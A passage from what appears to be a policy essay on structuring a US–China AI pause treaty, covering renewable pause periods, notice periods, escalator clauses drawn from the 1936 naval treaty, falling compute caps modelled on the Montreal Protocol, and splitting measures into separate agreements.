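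Gan's model can help estimate how long the first period of an AI pause might be. In the baseline, a 12-month pause is well within the model's cost limit, and the two countries could extend it by six months. A second extension to month 24 would fail unless monitoring were about 17 percent cheaper by then. Short, renewable periods would therefore let governments use better inspection tools as engineers finish them. The model does not include renewals, so the extension results come only from applying its cost limits at each date.

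A notice period protects the other side against an open exit, but not against a secret breakout. During the notice period, the departing country stays within the limits and the inspectors stay on site, so both countries can restart on the same day. The right length depends on how long each side needs to prepare. A leading country that takes two months to restart its research would be safe with three months' notice, and longer notice gives diplomats more time to save the deal. But if leaving lawfully takes two years, a government that fears falling behind may decide to cheat instead.

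Governments also need a way to loosen a limit without abandoning the whole treaty. After Japan walked out of the naval talks in 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan had not agreed to it by April 1937. It also let members build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. When Japan refused in 1938 to say what it was building, the three governments raised the limit on battleship size from 35,000 tons to 45,000, and the treaty stayed in force until the war.

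An AI treaty between the United States and China could include a clause for when another country trains a model above the treaty's cap. The cap would rise to that model's level for both parties, and the rest of the agreement would stay in force. Without such a clause, one outsider's training run would force both governments to choose between falling behind and leaving the treaty.

Terms for relaxing a limit because AI has become safer are harder to write. If a pause has only an end date, companies will plan for that date whatever safety researchers have learned. If it ends only when both governments agree that development is safe, either can prolong it indefinitely, and the other may walk out. A compromise would set tests that evaluators from both countries could run, and a review date on which the governments must either renew the pause or revise the tests.

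A fixed cap needs the opposite treatment because Finke's point about better methods implies that it loosens over time. The governments could write a falling schedule into the treaty, so that the cap drops to a third of its level each year unless both agree to keep it higher. If each reduction needed fresh consent, a reluctant government could weaken the limit by doing nothing. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, handles a similar problem by letting a two-thirds majority tighten its schedules for every member without new ratification. A majority vote would not help in a treaty with only two parties, so the reductions have to happen by default.

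Governments can also split AI measures among several agreements with different end dates. The United States and Russia still warn each other of certain missile launches because that promise was never part of New START. A US–China incident channel, a register of chips and a cap on training could also be separate agreements. If the cap then lapsed in a dispute over tariffs, the next negotiators could still use the register to locate the chips.
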